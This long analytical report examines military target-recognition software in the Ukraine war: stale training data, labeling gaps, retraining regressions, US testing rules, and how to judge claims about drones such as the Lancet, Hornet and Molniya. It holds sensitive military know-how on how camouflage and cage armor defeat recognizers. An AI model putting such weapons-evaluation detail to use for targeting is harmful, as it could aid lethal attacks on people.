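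Zvook's one-week figure is probably optimistic for vehicles, because a microphone network can record many drones of the same type in a few nights, whereas a new armor shell on a tank may appear in only a handful of blurred clips. ZIR's figure covers fitting hardware, so it doesn't show how long a software update takes on drones that already carry the kit.

A supplier who promises monthly updates has given only half of the information a buyer needs. Suppose L is the number of weeks between collecting the last training image and putting the new version into use, and T is the number of weeks between updates. The newest training image is L weeks old when an update arrives and L + T weeks old just before the next one, so over time

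average age of the newest training image = L + T/2

If a recognizer is updated every 4 weeks, and each update reaches the field 3 weeks after its newest training image was taken, that image is between 3 and 7 weeks old while the recognizer is in use, and 5 weeks old on average. If 2% of the enemy's vehicles take on a new form each week, then on average about 10% of them will have a form the recognizer has never seen.

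The turtle tanks show how a model could fall behind during such a delay. If a developer had stopped collecting images on 15 April 2024 and needed three weeks to label, retrain and test, the update would have been ready on 6 May. By then crews had fitted similar shells to other types of vehicle and added a second layer of cages to at least one tank.

Armies and developers make less precise claims about keeping up with these changes. A CSIS study concludes that AI software counters decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, but it also lists both among the most pressing problems for recognition algorithms. It gives no test result for either statement. A buyer can get better evidence by asking for supplier records that show the dates of the newest training image, the final test and the release for each recent update.

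### What half a million hours of video leave out

Delta, Ukraine's battle-management system, receives tens of terabytes of video, photographs, sound and text a day, according to CSIS. In June 2026, TechRadar reported that the company Enabled Intelligence planned to use 500,000 hours (about 57 years) of Ukrainian drone footage to train models for autonomous targeting and drone swarms (Hale, 2026, *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*).

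Hours of footage are a poor measure of how many different vehicles were filmed. A drone that circles one tank for an hour at 30 frames a second records 108,000 images of a single vehicle, in one place and one kind of weather. A count of different vehicles, broken down by type, covering and month, would be more informative.

Labeling is the other limit. Labeling one frame from each minute of the 500,000 hours, at 30 seconds per frame, would take 250,000 working hours, or about 140 years of full-time work for one person. Developers therefore use existing models to suggest labels, as the Avengers team did. This saves a great deal of work, but if the old model draws no box around a netted tank, a labeler who only checks the suggested boxes will miss the tank too, and the next model will learn to treat it as background.

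Hidden vehicles can also be lost before labeling. The Ukrainian video system VEZHA ranks live drone feeds by how much is happening in them and gives low priority to flights over relatively empty fields. This makes sense when analysts are scarce, but a field with a well-hidden tank also looks empty. If labelers work mainly from the high-priority feeds, the archive will have too few of the vehicles that are hardest for software to detect.

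Testers can find some of these vehicles afterward. When a tank drives out of a tree line, or soldiers capture the position and find one there, someone can go back to earlier footage of that spot and mark where the tank was. These images are especially useful for testing because their labels don't depend on the recognizer having found the tank.

Even a large collection contains few examples of a rare type. If one vehicle in 2,000 is of a new type, 10,000 labeled vehicles will include about five, too few to divide between training and testing. Developers may prefer to train on all five, which would leave none to test whether the recognizer has learned the type.

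Wrecks can be overrepresented in training data because they stay where drones can film them repeatedly. Suppose drones film ten burned-out T-72s every day for 30 days and ten working ones once each. The archive then holds 300 clips of wrecks and 10 of working tanks. If the labels give only the vehicle type, a network trained on these clips will learn mostly what a destroyed T-72 looks like. Operators who use VEZHA log events such as destroyed vehicles and attach screenshots. Those dated logs could be used to label later footage of the same vehicles as destroyed.

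The purpose of a collection also affects which vehicles get labeled. The Avengers team set out to classify Russian equipment, so its labelers have little reason to mark Ukrainian T-72s, ambulances or tractors. A recognizer trained on such data learns from few examples of the vehicles that would be most harmful to misidentify. ZIR, which trained its model on public images, does include civilian cars, minivans and trucks among its classes.

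### One average over three videos

An average can hide poor results on one video, even in a test on recent combat images. The vision-language model that Alblas and colleagues tested correctly classified 81%, 45% and 88% of the vehicles in the three videos from Ukraine. They don't report a combined score, but their results for groups of similar images add up to 225 correct out of 289, or 78%.

The same model scored 81.0% on clean public photographs, so a supplier could truthfully report that accuracy fell by only three points on combat video. That comparison would be poor because the model had to choose among 18 types in the photographs but only among broader classes in the video frames. It would also hide the video in which the model was wrong more often than right.

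The table shows how the researchers' error-finding tool grouped the 289 images. The tool takes each image's features from the vision-language model that classified the vehicles, subtracts the average features for its vehicle class, and compares the results.

| Group | Images | Accuracy | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, almost entirely from the second video | 57 | 44% | 32 |
| 1 | 34 | 82% | 6 |
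| 2 | 50 | 84% | 8 |
| 3 | 26 | 100% | 0 |
| 4 | 61 | 79% | 13 |
| 5 | 15 | 100% | 0 |
| Not assigned to a group | 46 | 89% | 5 |

Half of the model's 64 errors fall in group 0, which holds a fifth of the images. The model was right on 86% of the remaining images. If half of the images in use resembled group 0, overall accuracy would fall to about 65%, even with no change to the model or the vehicles.

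The tool found the weak group, but a tester who read only its generated descriptions would not know what to fix. The descriptions of groups 0 and 1 share four of their five terms (color, angle, background and lighting), although the model was right almost twice as often on group 1. Alblas and colleagues note that the records already showed which video an image came from.

When the Ukrainian images were combined with public photographs and footage from France and Norway, the tool sorted 2,197 images into 22 groups. Most groups came from a single collection, so the tool had mainly separated the pictures by source. The groups of Ukrainian images were less useful than groups of dog photographs, even though they were more compact and better separated, with a silhouette score of 0.83 compared with 0.67 on a scale from −1 to 1. Frames from one video resemble one another, so they form a compact group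 whether or not they share a cause of error.

The method did better when the researchers added the disturbances themselves. Adding blur, imitation snow and rain, bars or a covering edge to the dog photographs lowered a classifier's accuracy from 90% to 38%. The tool then formed three groups, one with the snow and rain images, one with only barred images, and one with mainly blurred images and those with a covering edge. It can therefore detect a strong, artificial disturbance, but a test with known disturbances doesn't show that it would find an unexpected one, such as a new type of cage.

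Alblas and colleagues conclude that their results "do not yet warrant fully automated" checking, although such models could speed up the work in the future. They suggest subtracting the average of each video instead of each vehicle class, which might reveal differences within a video. Testers still need to record the video, date, distance, covering and vehicle state for each image, and to report the worst group and how many images it contains.

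### What an update can break

Retraining changes weights that the network uses for every vehicle type. If most of the new images show tanks fitted with cages, training lowers the loss on those images even when that makes the network worse at recognizing tanks without cages. Researchers call the severe form of this effect catastrophic forgetting. Developers reduce it by keeping older images in the training data, but they can't assume that this has worked.

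Several earlier results show milder versions of the problem. Civilian detectors retrained on drone footage got worse at finding vehicles from the ground. Better training images for 30 vehicle types lowered a radar network's accuracy on ten others. A detector trained on improved images of multispectral nets did worse on camouflage overall.

A rise in overall accuracy can hide such losses. Suppose the old version classifies 900 of 1,000 archived images correctly and the new version 915. The new version may have corrected 50 errors and made 35 new ones. If 100 of the images show BMP-2s, and the new version made 28 new errors on those and corrected only 3, its accuracy on BMP-2s could have fallen from 90% to 65%. A tester should therefore compare the two versions image by image and look for vehicle types or coverings where the new errors cluster.

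| Part of the system | How retraining can spoil it | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Older forms of known vehicles | The network adapts to new images at their expense | Bare, netted and caged vehicles from earlier periods |
| Types without new images | A new cage or background becomes a sign of another type | Every listed type, including those that the update left alone |
| Calibration | The old temperature no longer suits the new raw outputs | Calibration error for each covering and type of footage |
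| Rejection threshold | The scale of the scores changes | Acceptance of known vehicles and rejection of new types, after resetting the cut-off |
| Outputs for state or side | Shared features change | Wrecks, working vehicles and both sides' vehicles |
| Human review | The number of flags rises or falls | Flags per hour on the current mix of vehicles |

Developers often compress a model to fit a drone's small computer, which can change the model's outputs. The final tests should therefore use the compressed version on the hardware the drones carry.

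Testers need two sets of images. A frozen set stays the same between updates, so it can show whether the software has stopped recognizing vehicles it used to recognize. A current set contains only vehicles filmed after the last training image, which makes it a better guide to performance at the front. If developers choose between versions by their scores on the frozen set, it gradually loses its value because each choice fits the software more closely to those images. The buyer should keep some images that the developers never see.

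A new variant may be too rare to test precisely. If a recognizer correctly names 12 of 15 vehicles with a new outer shell, it scores 80%, but its true rate could plausibly be from 55% to 93%. With the same score on 100 vehicles, the range narrows to 71–87%. An army may have good reasons to send out an update after testing it on 15 vehicles, but it should tell operators that the score is based on so few.

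Running the old and new versions on the same live video for a few days gives further evidence. Reviewers can focus on the vehicles that the two versions name differently, which takes much less time than checking everything. This comparison can't reveal a tank that both versions miss, so tests with vehicles at known positions are still needed.

### What US rules require

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023). It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets on their own once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. A weapon sent to attack any T-72 it finds counts as autonomous because, under the directive, a model of tank is not a "specific target group" that an operator can select. The weapon's choice of target then depends on the recognizer identifying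 the type correctly.

The directive doesn't cover unarmed platforms, munitions that an operator guides by hand, or systems that are not weapons. Its testing rules therefore don't apply to a recognizer that helps an analyst count tanks in reconnaissance video, even if commanders later use the count to plan attacks.

The directive requires realistic testing of the weapons it covers before they are used. The tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions, "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Testing only on clean vehicles would be hard to reconcile with that wording when the enemy uses nets, cages and decoys. But the directive doesn't set a minimum accuracy or name any coverings. Paul Scharre noted in a 2023 commentary for the think tank CNAS that the previous version set a stricter standard by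 requiring testing to "ensure" these results.

The Department of Defense directive also has rules for changes after a weapon's initial operational testing.

| Change | Requirement | What officials must still judge |
|---|---|---|
| The developer retrains the recognizer | Testing to make sure that critical safety features have not degraded | Whether naming older vehicles correctly is a critical safety feature |
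| Enemy crews change their vehicles and the software stays the same | Monitoring to identify when a new environment calls for more testing | How much the vehicles must change |
| The developer adds new types of target to an autonomous weapon, or modifies it for different countermeasures | New approval by senior officials, before formal development and again before fielding, if the difference is substantial enough to fall outside the earlier approval | Whether another tank or a new kind of cage is a substantial difference |

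Only some autonomous weapons need senior approval. Semi-autonomous weapons and certain defensive systems under human supervision don't need it, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it in cases of urgent military need. The waiver covers the senior review, while the testing rules are in a separate section.

The directive also requires evidence that developers can reprogram a system quickly. Thorough testing slows this down, which the directive partly addresses by calling for automated testing wherever feasible. Software can test a system on a fixed set of images in hours. Parking caged vehicles on a range and flying drones over them takes much longer, so an army that updates its system monthly would have to decide which changes justify a new field test.

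These rules may soon change, if they haven't already. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the department to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, dates the memorandum to 5 June 2026, which put the deadline at 3 September, and suggests that the update could change policy significantly. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions without rewriting them. A brief search found no report of a new version, so a legal reviewer should check for one before relying on the 2023 text.

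A newer rule for counter-drone weapons puts more weight on speed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on 28 September 2026 that bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless "a material change creates new risk", according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. It also tells them to reuse one another's test results and allows interim approvals when testing indicates low or manageable risk. The memorandum doesn't cover software that recognizes tanks. If the department adopted the same wording for that software, it would have to decide whether retraining counts as a material change, and whether a change in the enemy's vehicles counts when the software stays the same.

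Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires its parties, which include Russia and Ukraine but not the United States, to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be illegal. It doesn't prescribe tests or define when a software update makes a weapon new. Ukraine also had no formal legal or policy definition of an autonomous weapon at the time of the CSIS study.

The Pentagon also plans to rely more on experience in the field. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that in October 2026, officials working on the Pentagon's drive to adopt autonomous systems wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would decide which systems it buys in large numbers. Exercises can show how many vehicles a system misses if the organizers record where every vehicle is. Combat footage shows what a system attacked, but it rarely shows the vehicles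 it missed, such as a tank covered in netting.

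## Judging public claims of autonomous target recognition

Few people outside an army or a supplier ever see a confusion table or an acceptance test. They see a headline about a drone that picked its own target, a video that ends at the moment of impact, or a percentage in an official's speech. The people who publish these usually want the software to look either impressive or frightening, and they seldom mention the vehicles it missed. Five questions help with nearly all such claims:

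1. Which function does the claim describe?
2. Who made it first, and what do they gain if others believe it?
3. What did they count, and out of how many?
4. What were the conditions, such as the camera, the distance, the weather and any jamming?
5. Did the vehicles include caged, netted or wrecked ones, and types absent from the training data?

A claim may be true even if some of these questions have no public answer, but a reader can't rely on it for the points the unanswered questions cover.

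### Five functions behind one word

"Autonomous" can describe any of the functions in this table, and they differ greatly in difficulty.

| Function | What the software does | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Follows a route, sometimes by matching the ground with a stored map | Chooses the destination and the target |
| Lock-on | Follows an object that someone has marked | Finds the object, identifies it and marks it |
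| Detection | Draws boxes around possible vehicles | Decides what each one is and whether to attack |
| Classification | Names the type | Checks the name and decides whether to attack |
| Selection without a person | Picks an object and attacks it | Chooses the area and the types of target before launch |

Makers often mix these functions. Yaroslav Azhnyuk runs The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company whose Lupynis-10-TFL-1 attack drone is used by dozens of units. In NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), he says such software lets a drone navigate, choose a target or fly toward one autonomously. NPR's own description is narrower, with an onboard computer taking control for the last 500 meters of the flight. That is consistent with lock-on, but it doesn't establish whether a person or the software picked the target.

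CSIS found that the Ukrainian military uses "autonomous" and "unmanned" interchangeably. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. People steered all of the machines remotely, so this first "fully unmanned" operation provides no evidence about autonomous target recognition.

Even a drone that selects its own target may have had an easy task. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reported that a Swedish drone chose a target and bombed it using a map that a person had drawn. If a map limits the search to a field with one truck in it, the software only has to tell a truck from grass.

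### Who said it first

Ten news reports that repeat one press release amount to one source. Knowing who made the original statement and what stake they have in it helps a reader weigh the claim.

Ukraine uses the Hornet, a US-made drone, against supply trucks. In July 2026 the Russian drone designer Dmitry Kuzyakin told Russian state television that its makers had left the choice of target entirely to software, so it might hit a bus full of children, according to Фещук's *Эксперт объяснил принцип наведения американских дронов Hornet* (2026). In October he told the news agency RIA Novosti that the drone has no "smart AI" and runs preset algorithms for navigation and recognition, according to Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026). Both statements could be true, because a preset algorithm can also pick a target. But a Russian designer has reason to portray an enemy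 weapon both as a danger to civilians and as unsophisticated.

Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. For example, a Ukrainian manufacturer with a commercial interest in promoting machine-vision drones said in May 2025, after almost two years of testing them, that the technology was still "raw" and worked "mediocrely" on the small drones used at the front, according to the Institute for the Study of War.

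A manufacturer's failure to mention autonomous targeting can also be a reason to doubt that its weapon has it. CSIS's *Russia Probably Has Not Used AI-Enabled Weapons in Ukraine* examined an earlier claim that the KUB-BLA, an attack drone from the Russian arms maker Kalashnikov, used AI to pick targets. Nobody had offered evidence for the claim, and Kalashnikov had not mentioned such a feature, even though it had bragged about the drone's use in Ukraine. Such silence is weaker evidence when an army keeps a system secret than when a company advertises it.

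### What a success rate counts

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of Ukrainian drone strikes from about 10–20% to 70–80%. The figure is based on interviews with officials and manufacturers, and it concerns the approach to the target. Jamming and unskilled piloting cause many failures in that phase, and software that flies the last stretch avoids both. CSIS adds that Ukrainian forces count on coming within a "reasonable radius" rather than hitting a specific point. Neither the approach nor this level of accuracy requires the drone to distinguish a T-72 from a truck.

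CSIS also reports that units now need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. This is nearly the same claim as the reported rise in success rate, so it isn't independent support for the higher rate. At a success rate of 10–20%, a unit needs on average five to ten drones per success, and at 70–80% it needs fewer than two.

Euromaidan Press' *Forbes: Ukrainian AI drones claim 80% hit rate* (2025) summarizes an article by the journalist David Hambling. In it, developers claimed an 80% hit rate for drones with AI guidance, but frontline commanders reported mixed results and human pilots still did better.

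Claimed distances need the same scrutiny. According to CSIS, target recognition now works at an average of 1 kilometer in combat and up to 2 kilometers in the best conditions, compared with 300 meters earlier. The manufacturer cited by the Institute for the Study of War said FPV cameras can't recognize targets at 500 meters. The two sources may have had different cameras in mind, or one may have meant noticing a vehicle and the other identifying it. A claimed range means little without the share of vehicles that the software finds or identifies correctly at that distance.

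### Why strike videos show so few failures

Units publish hits and seldom publish misses. If h is the real hit rate, a the share of hits that someone publishes and b the share of failures, then

share of hits among published videos = h × a / [h × a + (1 − h) × b]

If a unit publishes half of its hits and 1% of its failures, hits make up 96% of its videos when the real hit rate is 30% and 99.5% when it is 80%. A viewer could hardly tell the good system from the poor one.

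www1.ru's *"Lancet" with AI destroyed Western equipment* (2026) describes a typical selection. The Lancet is a Russian attack drone made by ZALA, part of Kalashnikov. Crews showed off its IRRA guidance and recognition system with hits on 13 targets: three armored fighting vehicles, a tank, two radar stations, three pickups, a minivan, two trucks and a tracked carrier. The article doesn't say how many Lancets the crews launched, how many missed or who had found the targets.

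Counts of strike videos can also rise and fall for reasons unrelated to how well a weapon recognizes targets. Isegoria's *The Lancet operates in a hunter-killer team* (2025) quotes Hambling as reporting that Lostarmour, a Russian website that collects Lancet footage, recorded 180 strikes in August 2024, 81 in September, 100 in October and 24 in just over the first half of November. Hambling linked the decline to Ukrainian interceptors, which were shooting down the reconnaissance drones that Lancets depend on. He also wrote that Lostarmour has a semi-official role supplying data to ZALA.

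A filmed hit may not have destroyed the target. *Spiking The Guns* (2024), from the British defense think tank RUSI, quotes an officer who had seen his gun "destroyed" online several times although it still worked.

Above all, a video doesn't show whether software or an operator chose the target. If there is a box around a tank on the screen, software may have found the tank, or an operator may have drawn the box a second earlier.

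### The Lancet-3 and the pile of debris

Russia introduced the Lancet-3 with machine vision in mid to late 2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War. ZALA advertised automatic target identification, and The EurAsian Times' *Target Acquired! Russia's Notorious Lancet Kamikaze Drone Can Now Hunt Targets* traced one such claim to a Telegram channel called Military Chronicles. Videos from that autumn showed the words "target locked" and a box that moved with the target.

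In footage published in late January 2024, a Lancet-3 locks onto an armored vehicle, then diverts just before impact and hits a pile of debris. The Institute for the Study of War cites the clip, posted on YouTube and the Russian network VK, and an article by Hambling. One video can't establish a failure rate, but it shows that the lock could move from a vehicle to something else. The tracking apparently failed. A tracker compares patches of successive frames, so it can switch from the vehicle to debris with similar brightness and edges. Software that also kept checking whether the object was still a vehicle might have caught the error, although a classifier can mistake debris for a vehicle too.

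On 14 February 2024 Hambling wrote that the box and the message had disappeared from Lancet videos about two weeks earlier. He concluded that the developers had released the software too soon and withdrawn it. Breaking Defense's *The revolution that wasn't* reported that three specialists found this plausible. One of them, Alexander Kott, former chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory, said he had seen no independent confirmation and doubted that any could exist. Ukraine's Saker Scout drone had attracted similar publicity, and Stacie Pettyjohn of the think tank CNAS was equally skeptical that it could find and attack a target on its own.

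By March the display had changed again and now showed vehicle names, including the 2S1 self-propelled gun and the Leopard 2 tank, according to SOFX's *Russia’s Lancet Drone May Have Autonomous Targeting Capabilities* (2024). SOFX took this as a sign of automatic identification, which is a reasonable guess. But scout drones still found the target first and directed the Lancet to it, so the crew might have supplied the name. A 2S1 and a Leopard 2 are also easy to tell apart. Nobody has published how often the names were wrong.

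The Institute for the Study of War noted that Lancet footage showed strikes on artillery and rocket launchers but none on camouflaged targets. Even selected videos therefore don't show whether the Lancet can recognize modified vehicles.

### Tyuvik and the Russian swarm drone

Russian developers presented the Tyuvik, a light attack drone, in June 2024 and announced serial production in May 2025, according to the Russian newspaper Izvestia, as cited by the Institute for the Study of War. The developers say that the drone strikes autonomously after operators have determined the target, which is lock-on by the definitions in the table of functions. Russian specialists also claim that the autopilot uses image recognition together with preloaded maps. This suggests that it recognizes terrain, though a reader could easily take "image recognition" to mean that the drone identifies tanks.

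Another Russian drone is more likely to select its own targets. In May 2025 a Ukrainian radio specialist observed a group of six drones with wings painted in different colors, apparently so they could recognize one another. The Institute for the Study of War relays reports that this type detects, classifies and selects targets, and strikes without an operator's approval. This description closely matches the V2U, a drone that Ukraine's military intelligence took apart. Ukraine Frontlines' *Information from the Defence Intelligence of Ukraine* lists its parts, including an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer, a camera, a laser sensor and a 128-gigabyte drive for stored terrain. The drone also had a mobile-network modem with a Ukrainian SIM card, through which an operator could intervene.

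The parts show what the drone could do, but not how often it picked the right object or how often someone intervened over the modem.

The reported numbers are also hard to reconcile. The Institute for the Study of War reports 30 to 50 launches a day, in test groups of two to six. Ukraine Frontlines reports up to 500 attacks a night by May, but production of only up to 70 drones a day. That output could not sustain 500 attacks a night, so the larger figure probably includes other types of drone. A reader who took it as a count of autonomous strikes would overestimate them about tenfold.

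### Vehicles under the trees

In August 2026 Lenta.ru reported that Russian drones with AI can find vehicles under tree canopies. Its source was the Telegram channel Voyennaya Khronika, apparently the same Military Chronicles that had promoted the Lancet. The channel relied on footage of one strike on a Ukrainian HMMWV, a light armored vehicle, that carried a rocket launcher and stood under trees.

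The channel's explanation is technically sensible. Software can look for movement, changes between frames and parts of a vehicle instead of a complete outline. But the footage can't show that software detected this vehicle that way. A reconnaissance drone may have watched it drive in, or a person may have noticed it. The channel also didn't say how many vehicles under trees the drones had flown past.

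Lenta.ru went further, repeating the channel's conclusion that smart optics make hiding in a forest ineffective. However, foliage greatly lowered the detector's score in the TNO experiment, and the combined cameras at Fuzhou University missed three in ten camouflaged targets. These published results are consistent with the video, since detectors can still find some vehicles under trees, but they contradict the channel's conclusion.

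### The Hornet and what "authorized" means

Two drones share the name Hornet. Destinus makes an anti-aircraft drone that flew in Spain with software from Shield AI, UNIAN reported. Reports of its tests are not evidence about the other Hornet, which attacks trucks. Perennial Autonomy, founded by former Google head Eric Schmidt, makes that one. Schmidt, whose company sells some of the technology involved, argues that the war has produced one of the largest military revolutions in history, according to The Insider's *General AI* (2026).

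RFE/RL's article on zebra-striped trucks mentions "some experts" who think the Hornet can find and strike targets completely autonomously. It doesn't name them, so readers can't trace the claim from the article. The article also describes a "choose-and-forget" sequence, in which an operator selects an object, possibly one that software has flagged, and the drone completes the attack. This would let one person oversee several drones. Such a weapon would count as semi-autonomous under the US directive.

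Russian analysts who examined shot-down Hornets reached similar conclusions. Aktuálně.cz's *Pět metrů nad zemí a dvousetkilometrová rychlost. Tenhle dron odříznul Krym* reports that they found a radio control channel and two cameras, and that the drone locks on at about half a kilometer and doesn't need a permanent link to its operator. At the reported speed of 200 kilometers an hour, it covers that distance in nine seconds. A person could approve a clear target in that time but could hardly examine a doubtful one.

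The Russian commentator Yuri Knutov told aif.ru that the Hornet's memory holds images of buses, ambulances and civilians, and that it attacks such targets when its battery runs low. He also said Russian forces had used jamming to land one intact. If so, they could publish its list of target classes, but Knutov gave no list or other evidence.

Brave1's spokesperson told RFE/RL that drone strikes are "always authorized by a human". That sentence can describe three quite different arrangements.

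| What the person approves | What the software decides | Who can catch a wrong target |
|---|---|---|
| A vehicle that the person found | How to follow it | The person, before the lock |
| A vehicle that the software flagged | Which vehicles the person gets to see | The person, if the image and the time allow |
| A flight to an area, with a list of target types | Which object to hit | Nobody after launch |

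The choose-and-forget sequence belongs in one of the first two rows. If "authorized" also covers the third row, a drone could select its own target and the assurance would still be true. A legal reviewer should therefore ask what the operator saw when giving approval, and whether anyone could still cancel the strike.

There is also evidence against the word "always". Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defense minister, told the New York Times that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system against fuel storage and military equipment in occupied Crimea. He also said Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* relays both statements. Fedorov was in a position to know and had little to gain by contradicting the official line. But his account doesn't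 mention the Hornet, and he may have been describing rare tests.

### Ukraine's 2.2 seconds

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says its Avengers platform can identify 70% of enemy vehicles and equipment in video streams and detect a single unit in 2.2 seconds. The earliest source found for these figures is *Enemy equipment detected in 2 seconds*, the ministry's 2025 announcement from a conference in London. Avengers helps analysts search video, so neither figure measures how well a drone recognizes targets when it attacks on its own.

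The claim became stronger as media outlets repeated it. Digital State, a Ukrainian government news site, wrote that Avengers can "recognize and classify" 70% of enemy vehicles "in as little as 2.2 seconds", and that it detects camouflaged ones even in fog, snow or low light. Classifying is harder than detecting, "as little as" turns a typical time into a best case, and the ministry's announcement did not mention bad weather. In October 2026 UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?* put the 2.2 seconds in its headline, although its text attributes the figure to the ministry's 2025 statement.

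The ministry gave no test set, no conditions and no count of false detections. The 70% figure is hard to interpret without that count. Software that finds 70 of 100 vehicles is right in 70% of its reports if it also draws 30 wrong boxes, but in only 10% if it draws 630.

A claim that software found 70% of vehicles is uncertain because the people who counted the vehicles may have missed some. Suppose they labeled 80 vehicles in a set of videos and overlooked 20 under nets. If the software found 56 of the 80 and none of the other 20, a ministry could truthfully report 70%, but the software would have found 56% of the vehicles present. The 70% could also be an average that includes much worse results on poor footage.

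The 2.2 seconds (66 frames at 30 frames a second) could be the time the computer needs to process one image, the time a vehicle must stay in view before the system confirms it, or the delay before an alert reaches an analyst. Any of these could be useful to an analyst who watches several screens, but a buyer cannot judge accuracy from this figure.

### Two assessments from before 2026

The Institute for the Study of War concluded in June 2025 that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used AI drones on the battlefield at scale. It cited an article in the Ukrainian outlet Mezha that quoted the Ukrainian manufacturer who called the technology raw. He said that terminal guidance usually worked on fixed-wing drones that fly longer distances, but that quadcopters had trouble getting within range of a target and all of these drones had trouble following moving targets. Both armies had turned to fiber-optic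 drones, which a pilot steers through a cable that jamming can't affect. The institute also described a Ukrainian mothership drone, said to find and strike targets up to 300 kilometers away with two smaller drones, but judged its actual autonomy unclear because tests were still under way.

CSIS found that, up to December 2024, no system on the battlefield was yet autonomous, meaning able to pursue a goal independently in unpredictable conditions. Human operators decided whether to attack. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI functions, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it built that year. The officials and manufacturers CSIS interviewed had reasons to exaggerate progress, so their admission of its limits is more credible than the success rates they reported.

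A later claim, if true, would qualify the CSIS finding. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that Kokhanovskyy, a senior figure in the Ukrainian defense industry, said in June 2026 that Ukraine had sent ten drones against Russian soldiers in a one-off test in 2024 with no human control. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar and treats it as unconfirmed. Kokhanovskyy said the drones sent back no video, so there is probably little to check. He also said everything the drone sees "will be killed". If that is accurate, the software had to detect targets but did not have to tell a soldier from a civilian or one vehicle from another.

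### What recovered drones have added in 2026

The best evidence of drones selecting targets without a person comes from a Russian attack on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed three civilians. In August, The New York Times reported the findings of Ukrainian forensic teams, drone specialists and air defense officers. According to Meduza's (2026) summary of the report, the wrecked Molniya drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and air defense officials detected no radio traffic from the group of about six. The drones' computers were unencrypted, so investigators could read the stored terrain images and the classes of objects the software would attack.

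People had sent the drone toward a gas station, and the software, trained to recognize objects such as propane tanks, picked the final aim point. The drone hit an apartment building on the way. The Insider, Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) and others all rely on the New York Times, so their agreement adds no confirmation. But there is physical evidence on several separate points: no antenna, no radio signal and a readable list of targets. Investigators also examined intact test drones.

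These drones didn't need a pilot to confirm the target. Earlier Russian drones with AI guidance generally did, according to Mint's *Is Russia using Nvidia minicomputers to power AI drones?* But the investigators describe tests between May and July 2026, and a propane tank at a known gas station is a much easier target than a battle tank with cage armor. The propane tank doesn't move, nobody rebuilds it every few weeks, and its location narrows the choice before the software analyzes any images. The case is therefore not evidence that Russian drones can recognize armored vehicles on their own.

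Many other reports on wrecked weapons rely only on the parts found. When Ukraine's military intelligence found an Nvidia Jetson in the S-71 Monochrome cruise missile, it said only that the module "may indicate" AI, according to Censor.NET's *DIU has detected Nvidia Jetson in Russian "Monochrom" missile*. UNITED24 Media wrote that a similar computer in an upgraded Shahed drone was "believed to enable" target recognition. Tom's Hardware reported that a Ukrainian general, Vladyslav Klochkov, made a stronger claim about another Shahed version while criticizing the slow pace of Ukrainian procurement. A Jetson can match terrain, follow a locked object or run a classifier, and only the software shows which of these it did.

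The Kyiv Independent's *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones* (2026) describes specialists who had recovered a magnetic sensor from a Geran drone and were still investigating its purpose and whether Russia could deploy it at scale. A manufacturer may be able to fit a part to a few drones without being able to fit it to thousands.

The table grades the evidence for each claim. A strong grade requires a test that outsiders can check and a count of failures as well as successes. No claim here meets that standard. Physical examination or several independent accounts get a moderate grade, and a statement from an interested party or selected footage gets a weak one.

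| Claim | Earliest source traced | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The Lancet-3 locks onto vehicles | ZALA and published videos, including one failure | Moderate |
| The Lancet-3 identifies types by itself | ZALA, a Telegram channel and names on a screen | Weak |
| The Tyuvik completes an attack after a person picks the target | Its developers | Weak |
| The Russian swarm drone can select targets | Ukrainian specialists and an examination of parts | Moderate that it has the hardware, weak on accuracy |
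| Russian drones find vehicles under trees | A Telegram channel, with one strike | Weak |
| The Hornet locks onto a target and finishes the attack | RFE/RL's description and Russian analysis of wrecks | Moderate |
| The Hornet selects targets alone | Unnamed experts and Russian commentators | Weak |
| A person authorizes every Ukrainian drone strike | A Brave1 spokesperson, contradicted in part by Fedorov | Weak as a universal claim |
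| Avengers finds 70% of enemy vehicles | Ukraine's defense ministry | Weak |
| Software chose the aim point in Zaporizhzhia | Ukrainian investigators, through one newspaper | Moderate |

### The case that recognition already works at scale

Supporters of these claims can point first to the number of systems. Ukrainian investigators have found Jetson Orin modules in four families of Russian weapons, and variants of the module start at $249, so cost no longer keeps recognition off small drones. The Zaporizhzhia drones show that at least one Russian team has gone beyond lock-on. Dozens of Ukrainian units use the TFL-1, and Hornets have hit trucks far behind the front, where a continuous video link is hard to maintain. Ukraine's drones also produce more than 50,000 video streams a month, according to UNITED24 Media, far more than people could search without software.

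On this view, the missing test results prove little because armies have good reason to hide them. The software also may not need to be very good. Kott told Breaking Defense that in many cases "20 percent is good enough, much better than nothing". If a drone costs a few thousand dollars and a fuel truck is worth much more, an army could deploy a recognizer that misses most netted vehicles and still consider it a success.

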